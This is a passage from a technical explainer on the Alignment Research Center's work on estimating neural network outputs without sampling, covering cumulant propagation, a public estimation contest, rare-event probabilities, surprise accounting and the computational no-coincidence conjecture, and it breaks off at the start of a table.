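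The network takes in n numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies them by a weight matrix, applies a simple function such as ReLU to each result, and repeats this for L hidden layers of n neurons each. A last matrix produces the outputs. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all possible inputs. The algorithm is given the weights of one particular network and must estimate the averages for that network, rather than for random networks in general. Sampling would estimate them by running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results, with a squared error proportional to 1/N.

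### Passing statistics through the layers

Cumulant propagation passes a summary of how the neurons' values are distributed from each layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of single neurons, and second-order cumulants are their variances and the covariances between pairs. A third-order cumulant measures a relation among three neurons that doesn't show in any pair. For example, if someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up exactly when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, but the three together are not, and their third-order cumulant isn't zero.

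If neurons are independent, every cumulant that links them is zero. Leaving out all cumulants above some order K therefore means presuming that the neurons have no relations beyond those that show in groups of K or fewer. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the inputs, whose cumulants we know exactly. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all the others are 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix. Each neuron receives a weighted sum, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the earlier means. A covariance combines all the earlier covariances, each multiplied by two weights, and a third-order cumulant uses three weights. This step is exact.
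3. Pass them through the activation function. The result depends on the full shape of the distribution, so this step is approximate.
4. Discard everything above order K and go on to the next layer. After the last matrix, the means are the estimate.

For the activation step, we treat each neuron's input as roughly a bell curve, which is reasonable in a wide network because the input is a sum of many small terms. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for an exact bell curve, so they act as corrections to its shape. A Hermite expansion then writes the activation function as a constant, plus a multiple of a straight line, plus a multiple of a parabola, and so on, with pieces that are uncorrelated with one another when the input follows the bell curve. If two neurons have inputs with covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

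c₁c₁′C + ½c₂c₂′C² + ⅙c₃c₃′C³ + …,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the sizes of the pieces for one neuron and c₁′, c₂′ and so on those for the other. When C is small, the first term is nearly the whole sum.

In an invented example, neuron A receives the first input, and neuron B receives 0.6 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second. Both then have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After a ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, which we can calculate exactly. The ReLU's straight-line piece has size ½ for both, so the first term of the series gives an output covariance of 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The true value is 0.180, and the parabola's term would supply most of the difference. A neuron in the next layer receives A's output minus B's and applies another ReLU. With K = 1, Wu and colleagues track the means and also the average variance. With K = 2, they track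 all the variances and covariances.

| Quantity | K = 1 | K = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the outputs of A and B | 0 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Variance of A's output minus B's | 0.682 | 0.382 | 0.322 |
| Mean output of the next neuron | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.178 |

Tracking the covariance removes more than half of the error. Even the exact covariance would only lower the estimate to 0.227, because the difference between the two outputs doesn't follow a bell curve. On about 35% of inputs, both neurons are off and the difference is exactly zero. If 256 neurons fed into the next one instead of two, the sum would be much closer to a bell curve.

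### Why the errors cancel in a wide network

A rough estimate shows how the unexplained errors scale with the width n. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so the first term that K = 2 leaves out, which contains the square of the covariance, is about 1/n. The variance of a neuron in the next layer is a sum over all n² pairs of neurons in the earlier layer. Each pair's error is multiplied by two weights, whose product has a random sign and a size of about 1/n, so it contributes about 1/n² to the sum. If all the signs lined up, which is the kind of case a proof has to allow for, the n² errors would add up to about 1, as large as the variance itself. With unrelated signs, they add up to about 1/n, or 0.004 at width 256.

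Wu and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into two theorems. Both hold for a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. They describe what happens as n grows, for any target error ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The first theorem is that some estimator has mean squared error of order ε² and running time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same time, since it needs 1/ε² samples at about n² operations each. The second theorem is that the running time falls to order n/ε², which is n times less than sampling needs, if ε² is also at most of order 1/n².

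Both theorems average the squared error over random weights, so they guarantee nothing about any single network. A network chosen to defeat the estimator could have a much larger error. The theorems also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, the function used in most of the experiments. The researchers believe that more work would extend the results to general activation functions.

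These theorems show that an estimator's errors cancel in a typical random network. They only had to be proved once, and anyone can now use the estimate on a new network without proving anything about that network. A compact proof has to be redone for each set of weights.

### A neuron is not independent of itself

The errors cancel only because Wu and colleagues corrected for two cases where they otherwise wouldn't. One is the variance of a neuron's output. The series for covariances gives this variance if we put in the same neuron twice, but C is then the variance of the neuron's input, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In the example, the first term of the series would put the variance of A's output at 0.25 instead of 0.341. The next layer multiplies each variance by the square of a weight, which is never negative, so the shortfalls of all n neurons add up. Wu and colleagues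 avoid this by calculating the variances directly, as in the example.

The other correction applies when K is odd. With K = 1, the method drops all the variances, which also enter the next layer with positive weights. Tracking their total is enough to make the error shrink as the network gets wider. Tracking each variance separately would make the estimate more accurate, but the researchers track only the total, to match how they treat higher orders. For K = 3, they track a similar total of fourth-order cumulants.

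They tested the method with and without the two corrections on networks with four hidden layers. With the corrections, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicts. Without them, it stops shrinking as the network gets wider, and the method can no longer compete with sampling. Both versions leave out some relations on the assumption that they don't matter, but that assumption holds only for the corrected version. They report that mathematical analysis of the error led directly to both corrections.

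### How far the advantage reaches

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks between 4 and 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and tracked cumulants up to order 4. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs. They compared each estimate with sampling that used the same number of operations.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10 at most. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave similar results to ReLU.

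The researchers conjecture that the error, measured relative to the spread of the network's output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. In the tests, the error grew roughly in proportion to L^K at larger depths, so doubling the depth multiplies it by about 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth, because it depends only on the number of samples. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

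The operation counts slightly favor cumulant propagation because they leave out repeated work that the researchers' code does but a better implementation could skip. In elapsed time on a graphics processor, cumulant propagation still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller. The researchers attribute this to a small fraction of operations that their code performs inefficiently, and expect that more programming would fix it.

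### Where the cost goes

Estimation time rises steeply with accuracy because more accurate estimates use a higher order k, which requires a table with an entry for every group of k neurons. The table below gives the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts.

| Order K | Entries in the largest table at width 256 | Operations with full tables | Operations with factorized tables |
|---|---|---|---|
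| 1 | 256 | 4n²L | the same |
| 2 | 65,536 | 7n³L | the same |
| 3 | 16.8 million | (7/3)n⁴L + 252n³L | 30n³L² + 39n³L |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | (5/4)n⁵L + 224n⁴L | 24n⁴L² + 26n⁴L |

A network of this width with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, and the third-order table has about 50 times as many entries. Many of these are repeats, since the order of the three neurons doesn't matter, but 2.8 million entries remain without them. The factorized version avoids writing out the table by storing smaller tables from which the entries can be computed, much as a single column pattern and a single row pattern could replace most of the attention table in the largest-number network. The factorization is exact, so the final answer is the same. It reduces the stored size from n³ to a multiple of n², which is 256 times smaller at this width if we ignore constants.

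The constants matter a lot, though. Based on the leading terms in the table, the factorized version at order 3 reduces computation by a factor of about five at width 256 with four hidden layers. Its computation grows with the square of the depth, so the reduction disappears by around 27 layers. The full factor of n in the second theorem appears only in much wider networks.

For this problem, giving up proof avoids the blowup that Gross and colleagues met when they bounded a product of matrices without multiplying it out. The method multiplies by every matrix and then passes the result through the nonlinear layers. The error is typically tiny in wide, shallow networks, but the method does worse as networks get deeper.

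### A contest at greater depth

ARC is very confident that better methods exist. In 2026 it opened the problem to outsiders through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. AIcrowd multiplies each entry's squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses, so a method that uses less compute can beat a slightly more accurate one. The original rules counted any share below one half as one half.

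The first practice networks had 8 layers and a width of 256. In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks have 32 layers and the same width, with a budget of 272 billion operations per network, enough to run roughly 65,000 inputs. The best methods in this phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its first estimator, which tracked all the covariances, did worse than plain sampling. The team replaced it with a sampler that balances its inputs so that some of their errors cancel, and scored 23 times better.

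A participant who posts as jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods, with help from a language model, in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). The findings come from unreviewed forum write-ups, and most of the teams near the top published nothing. Tracking means and covariances alone left a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, however much of the budget was available. Nearly all of this error came from the estimated means. Each layer adds a small error to them, which later layers neither shrink nor enlarge, so the errors build up over all 32 layers.

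Much of this error turned out to be a shared bias. One participant cut the squared error to about a third by multiplying all the estimates by 0.992. At this depth, the correction worked as well as tracking all the third-order cumulants and took about one five-hundredth of the computation. The number was measured, and nobody has derived it from theory. So even with random weights, the errors left by a careful method can share a pattern that its designers didn't know about.

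Another participant found that the errors of different layers partly cancel each other, so a correction inside one layer can make the final answer worse, and the error left uncancelled grows as it passes through later layers. This helps explain why adding higher orders did little. The advantage of ARC's own third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable.

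Some teams used the analytic estimates to improve a sampler. If an algorithm can calculate the true average of some neurons partway through the network, it can compare that with the average over its random inputs and correct the final answer accordingly. This cut one team's sampling error by a factor of 2.4 on networks it hadn't used for tuning. In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry describes Team Puffi's new sampling-free method, which compresses the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. At a depth of 32, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and about half that of the fourth-order method, with roughly one two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's computation. It was still eight times worse than well-spread sampling.

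Sampling won at this size, but which approach is better depends on the shape of the network. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another participant measured the squared error of a sampling-free estimator against matched sampling on networks of many shapes. The table below gives the ratio of the two errors at three widths. A ratio below 1 means the sampling-free estimator was more accurate.

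| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The two methods tie at almost exactly the size of the Phase 1 networks, which have width 256 and depth 32. However, comparing them at equal computation favors the sampling-free method, because more computation would reduce the sampler's error but not the error of a method that stops at a fixed order.

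The organizers said they made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. The change cuts the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which would lower the conjectured error at order 3 by a factor of about 500. In *Everything we tried*, a one-person team, 504aldo, reported holding about tenth place with a factorized third-order method that uses a quarter of the computing budget. Entries close on October 17, 2026, and when Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks. The prizes for algorithmic ideas won't settle the question either, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, a preference the score prizes don't have.

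### Errors that repeat during training

ARC wants to use such estimates to train networks, which means relying on them at every step, so even small errors may matter. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, both with four hidden layers, for 256 steps. One version estimated the mismatch between the networks by sampling, and the other by cumulant propagation with K = 2, with a similar amount of computation per step. Both versions learned, but cumulant propagation was slightly less efficient.

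Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their guarantees cover random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins. Second, sampling errors are new at each step and tend to cancel over many steps. Cumulant propagation gives the same answer every time for the same weights, so its error can push training in the same direction repeatedly. They leave a remedy to future work.

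### Rare outputs

Training with estimates appeals to ARC mainly because sampling may miss a rare and very harmful event, and training then won't correct it. To test cumulant propagation on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold, which is very small in some networks.

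Such a test has to measure relative error. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only a millionth, but it could mislead someone deciding whether a model is safe to give to millions of people. With N samples and a true probability p, the typical error of sampling is 1/√(pN) times p. When p is equal to 1/N, the error is as large as the probability itself. When p is 100 times smaller, the error is ten times the probability, because the rare run that includes an event gives an estimate 100 times too high. When p is below 1/N, guessing zero has a smaller typical error than sampling.

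The researchers used K = 3 on networks 256 neurons wide, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, the relative error was under 30%. Sampling would need over 1,000 times as much computation to do as well. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero, so none could usefully estimate the probability of an event that happens once in a billion inputs.

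The third-order cumulants account for much of this success. Suppose a quantity nearly follows a bell curve but has a slight skewness of 0.1. By the standard correction formula, this skewness lowers the chance of exceeding the average from 50% to 49.3%, but raises the chance of being more than four standard deviations above the average from about 32 in a million to about 65 in a million. A third-order cumulant that matters little for an average output can therefore double the estimated probability of a rare one.

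Wu and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with this. One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each neuron's input, then assumed a bell curve. It was more accurate than guessing zero but less accurate than the methods that also used third-order cumulants. Another alternative also estimated the third-order cumulants from samples. It was still less accurate than cumulant propagation, so calculating these cumulants from the weights was more accurate than measuring them on a comparable number of inputs.

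### The same question in trained transformers

Wu and Hilton's earlier experiments, on trained transformers, had the opposite result. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains how they developed their method, which splits and recombines a model's last internal state. They first fitted a bell curve to that state, but the curve described the middle of the distribution much better than the tails, where the rare outputs are. The useful step was splitting the state into uncorrelated parts, so they kept that and dropped the curve. One part is a single direction and the other is the rest of the state, and a sorting algorithm checks every combination without listing them all.

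With about 100,000 runs of the model, this method did better than the fitted bell curve but worse than both versions of importance sampling that the researchers tried. One version raises the probability of each word that seems to promote the target output. The other moves from prompt to prompt by swapping words, favoring swaps that make the target more likely.

The results on transformers don't contradict those on random networks, because the comparisons differ in several ways. The transformers were trained, and the method tested on them analyzed only their last layer, whereas cumulant propagation follows the distribution through every layer. The random-network test also didn't include importance sampling, which performed best on the transformers, so nobody has shown that cumulant propagation would beat a search for rare inputs even on random networks. Such a search may have less structure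 to exploit in a random network, where no part of the computation was shaped to produce the output in question.

Hilton said that ARC had not shown that mechanistic methods can match sampling in realistic transformers. A trained model has a lot of structure that a mechanistic algorithm has to find and use, he said, so ARC went back to networks that have none.

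## Whether a short explanation always exists

ARC's plan for trained networks works only if their structure always has a short description. ARC expects this because it believes surprising behavior always has a reason. Critics reply that some facts have no explanation shorter than a check of every case.

### Counting surprise in bits

In the Alignment Research Center's post on compact proofs, Hilton measures explanations with a method called surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total surprise of a fact is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains in the fact once we accept the explanation. The explanation has one bit of surprise for every two-way choice that had to come out a particular way for it to be true.

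Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit read the same eight inputs, and one final gate combines their outputs. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

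| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each has a surprise of 1 bit. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so knowing the gate lowers the surprise of each output to 0.415 bits.

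The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, either both do or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. It makes the two halves disagree more often, which raises the chance that at least one of them outputs TRUE from 75% to 78.1%, but the total barely changes.

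Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half output the opposite of the top half, so one half always outputs TRUE, and so does the final OR gate.

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, so dropping the requirement of proof did not make it shorter. Hilton had reason to think that no shorter explanation exists, because he built the circuit himself. He chose the top half at random, made the bottom half a negated copy of it, and joined the two with an OR gate. Fixing the bottom half and the final gate took 23 two-way choices, which equals the explanation's total surprise in bits. With 20 inputs, the same construction would give a 59-bit explanation, while a brute-force proof would have to check 1,048,576 cases.

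Most functions have no short description. We can write any function of eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs as a table of 256 bits, and fewer than one table in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the table, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. But a randomly filled table outputs TRUE about half the time, which is what we would guess without any explanation. Hilton expects the same of cryptographic hash functions. If a network has memorized unrelated facts, he accepts a table of those facts as its explanation unless someone finds one with less total surprise.

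Statisticians use a similar sum, called minimum description length, to choose between models of a dataset. They add the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data given the model. In Hilton's example, the data would be 256 outputs, all TRUE, and the best model would be "always TRUE", which does not describe the circuit. Surprise accounting instead starts from a particular circuit and measures how well we understand why it always outputs TRUE.

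The bit counts depend on the set of circuits that the circuit could have been, which Hilton calls the reference class. He assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the gates could also have been XOR gates, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, the best explanation would take about 27.7 bits instead of 23. If the reference class contained only circuits built by Hilton's recipe, all of them would always output TRUE, so there would be nothing to explain. ARC's researchers said they had not solved the problem of how to choose a reference class.

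### Reasons that are quick to use

Whether short explanations exist is too easy a question if we count only bits and ignore estimation time. Suppose only one circuit in 2^100 has some property. We can then identify any circuit that has it by its position in a list of all such circuits, which takes 100 fewer bits than writing the circuit out. But using that description requires first testing every circuit. So the interesting question is whether a short explanation exists that a computer can also use quickly.

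ARC's optimism comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain why, though perhaps not to prove it. In a real example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture.

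### A conjecture about circuits

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a version of this principle precise. ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023, after discarding some simpler versions. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could recognize nearly all of these by trying a few random inputs. Deep random circuits also often output the same value on every input, so the property wasn't surprising.

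The final version uses reversible circuits, in which every gate has a different output for each possible input, so no information is lost. Such a circuit maps each string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input as well as a random function would, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. We then expect about a million such cases, and the chance of none is around 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by luck.

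Yet some circuits do have it. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this sort, and that a short text can point it out. More exactly, there is an algorithm V that receives a circuit and a text π, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of what it reads). It satisfies two conditions:

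- For every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC believes that the advice could probably be nearly proportional to the size of the circuit.

### How this differs from asking for short proofs

Proving that a circuit lacks property P takes only one input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the circuit. Proving that a circuit has the property means ruling out a trillion inputs when n = 20. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Whether a circuit has property P is therefore a coNP question, since the violating input is a certificate for "no".

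Neyman also shows that deciding whether a reversible circuit has property P is as hard as any question in coNP. For any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and a TRUE-or-FALSE output, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips all of z whenever D(x) is FALSE. If z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when D(x) is TRUE. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs TRUE (the post's footnote states this backwards). Deciding whether a circuit can ever output TRUE is the standard hard problem of the field. Jordan (2013) found in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* that deciding whether two reversible circuits always do the same thing is also among the hardest questions in coNP.

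If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, its advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think that NP and coNP are different. If they are, any proof system has circuits with property P whose shortest proofs grow faster than every polynomial. Under the conjecture, those circuits would still have short explanations, which makes it the most exact version of the claim that explanations can be shorter when they don't have to be proofs.

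Explanations could be shorter than proofs because V is allowed to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n combinations of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of breaking property P. On average one of them does, and the chance that none does is about 37%. Some of these circuits will therefore have property P by luck, and there may be nothing to say about them except that they leave the first n bits unchanged. So V should accept that observation as an explanation, even though about 63% of the circuits it describes lack the property. These mistakes are acceptable because hardly any random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

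In a LessWrong discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher says that V could even begin by flagging every circuit whose mix of gates looks unusual. Acceptance by V is therefore much weaker than a proof. If no advice makes V accept, the circuit certainly lacks property P. But V may accept up to 1% of random circuits, while ARC thinks the share with P is exponentially small, so almost every random circuit that V accepts could lack P.

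The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. ARC suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that if the conjecture holds with 99%, it also holds with any percentage below 100%, given one further assumption about how problems in NP translate into one another. In this argument, the limits on the advice length and the running time grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so an explanation may have to be longer the closer it comes to a proof.

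### What a counterexample would look like

The conjecture is unlikely to be either proved or refuted. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. Refuting it would also settle a famous open problem by showing that NP and coNP are different, because if they were equal, V could check short proofs and the conjecture would hold. This argument appears in the forum post on amplification, though its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. Many theoretical computer scientists share that view, according to an ARC researcher who has discussed it with several of them. As of late September 2026, ARC's list of posts included no proof or refutation.

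The available evidence is from easier cases. ARC first studied triangles in random graphs, networks of points joined by randomly chosen edges. With three groups of 10,000 points and a 1% chance of an edge between any two points in different groups, we expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. Ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that, in large enough graphs, any graph with such an excess has advice no longer than a fixed multiple of its number of edges. A checker can use this advice in time roughly proportional to the number of edges, which is too little to count the triangles one by one. ARC then moved on because the setting was too simple to be interesting. It also generated small reversible circuits that have property P and reports that the reason was obvious every time. Nobody knows whether this continues for large circuits.

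One skeptic in the LessWrong discussion cites the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The skeptic argues that heuristic arguments won't avoid this problem, because any system of arguments will have true statements that only astronomically long arguments can support. The skeptic adds that most true statements are arbitrary. For example, if a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, the only explanation is that running it gives that result.

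ARC answers that a program stopping after 100 steps isn't surprising enough to need a reason. Ten bits can name 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no explanation. ARC expects a reason only when the odds against a coincidence are greater than the number of places someone could have looked for one. Property P meets this standard for large n. This rules out most of the skeptic's examples, but it doesn't show that every fact that meets the standard has a short reason.

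A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of ever larger circuits that all have property P and whose required advice grows faster than any polynomial. Nobody could present such a family and give an ordinary proof that all its members have P, because that proof would itself serve as short advice. ARC agrees, but notes that someone might still show indirectly that each possible V fails on some circuit.

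Hiding the structure of a circuit wouldn't produce a counterexample either. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study how to obfuscate reversible circuits by making random local changes to them, so that the result does the same thing but reveals nothing else. Someone could rewrite the circuit that flips every bit this way until it looked random. The original circuit and the random choices made during the rewriting would still be a short explanation, because V could repeat the rewriting and check that it produces the same circuit. Someone who had only the finished circuit might never find this explanation, but the conjecture is only about whether one exists.

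### Random neural networks that behave like random functions

The conjecture is about circuits, but ARC is interested in neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks to replace the random circuits. They needed networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a coincidence across many inputs isn't surprising.

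Dunbar and Aaronson found that the outputs of wide, deep networks for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is zero. The tanh function qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel, but ReLU doesn't, because its average is 0.399. With ReLU, every input contributes the same positive amount on average, and this shared part makes the outputs more alike at each layer. If the signals from two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after one, two and three layers of ReLU, and the correlation approaches 1 with depth. Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output changes these values to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and the correlation approaches zero.

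Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. They say they are agnostic about whether this version is true.

As written, though, the property doesn't seem to be rare. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs for different inputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input, and so will have the property by luck. A checker that accepts all of these can't reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the output coordinates to be negative would probably fix this, because we would then expect a random network to have a very large number of such inputs.

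The theorem also relies on an approximation that ignores small effects in networks of finite width, and it shows only that the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks as a power of the width. For random reversible circuits, other researchers have proved that the dependence is exponentially small.

### The matching sampling principle

Property P either holds or doesn't, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) usually wants to estimate an average. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how much advice and time this takes. ARC states it for networks M_θ with weights θ. Each network takes a question c and a random input x, and returns a number. For example, c could be a prompt, x the random choices that determine a chatbot's reply, and the number 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The task is to estimate the network's average output over x for a given c.

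For every architecture, according to the principle, there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is advice π of size at most O(|θ|), meaning no more than a constant times the size of the weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator meets three requirements:

- It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about what it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random questions c, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over x, also averaged over c. Sampling with 1/ε² inputs has the same expected error.
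- It is mechanistic.

ARC's first draft of the principle had no question c, so a π containing just the average could satisfy it. With random questions this no longer works, because a 100-bit c gives 2^100 averages, far too many to fit in π. The estimator only has to do well on average over the questions, because a single question could encode a hard computational problem, and π can't contain advice for every such question.

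ARC limits the size of π partly so that it can learn the advice alongside the weights without slowing training much. It also expects this much advice to be enough, on the philosophical grounds that an object with far more separate pieces of structure than parts would itself be an outrageous coincidence. The principle therefore relies on the same intuition as the conjecture about circuits.

The estimator doesn't have to check that its advice is true. Suppose each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function, and someone picks the setting whose function has the average furthest from what anyone would expect. The advice can include this fact, but not a short demonstration of it. If the estimator had to confirm such claims, ARC would multiply the time limit by the size of θ. The estimate would then take a trillion times longer for a network with a trillion weights, which ARC considers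 impractical.

### The word "mechanistic"

Random sampling already satisfies the first two requirements on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third, that the estimator be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator never assumes the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has.

For example, suppose that nothing known about a network suggests its average output differs from zero, and that it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2^n, because it would still take the average over the untested inputs to be zero. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and the estimator may answer 1 only when it is given that explanation.

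To illustrate why a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling, ARC describes a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple heuristic estimate is 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If all 2^100 inputs behaved like separate coin flips, a gap that size would be too large to be chance, so some structure must explain it. For example, several gates might read the same input, which would create a correlation that the advice can describe.

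Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter. The circuit then has just 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% is an ordinary result for 1,024 coin flips. The advice can be just a list of those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases itself. With time for only 512 runs, it would check half the cases and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling. Because this advantage is small, ARC hopes only to match sampling in general, but it expects to beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure.

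In the most general case, the architecture is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and the weights θ are a program that has to stop after a million steps. If the principle holds here, one estimator can handle every program of this kind, given advice no longer than a multiple of the program's length. Any other architecture is a program that reads weights, so the same estimator would establish the principle for all of them.

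In another version of this case, there are no weights and the question c is itself a randomly chosen program, so the estimator gets no advice. Any particular 100-bit program is rarely chosen, so at first the estimator can get it wrong with almost no effect on its average error. But as ε shrinks, the permitted error falls below that program's contribution, and the estimator must get it right. ARC calls this version "arguably bold", since the estimator would probably have to search systematically for the structure of every program.

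### Proven and unproven cases

The Alignment Research Center has made the most progress on problems that need no advice. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers three of them, each of which involves estimating the average of a product of many random factors. The method multiplies in one factor at a time, and after each step it keeps only the part of the product that is likely to matter most to the final answer.

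| Problem | Advice | Result |
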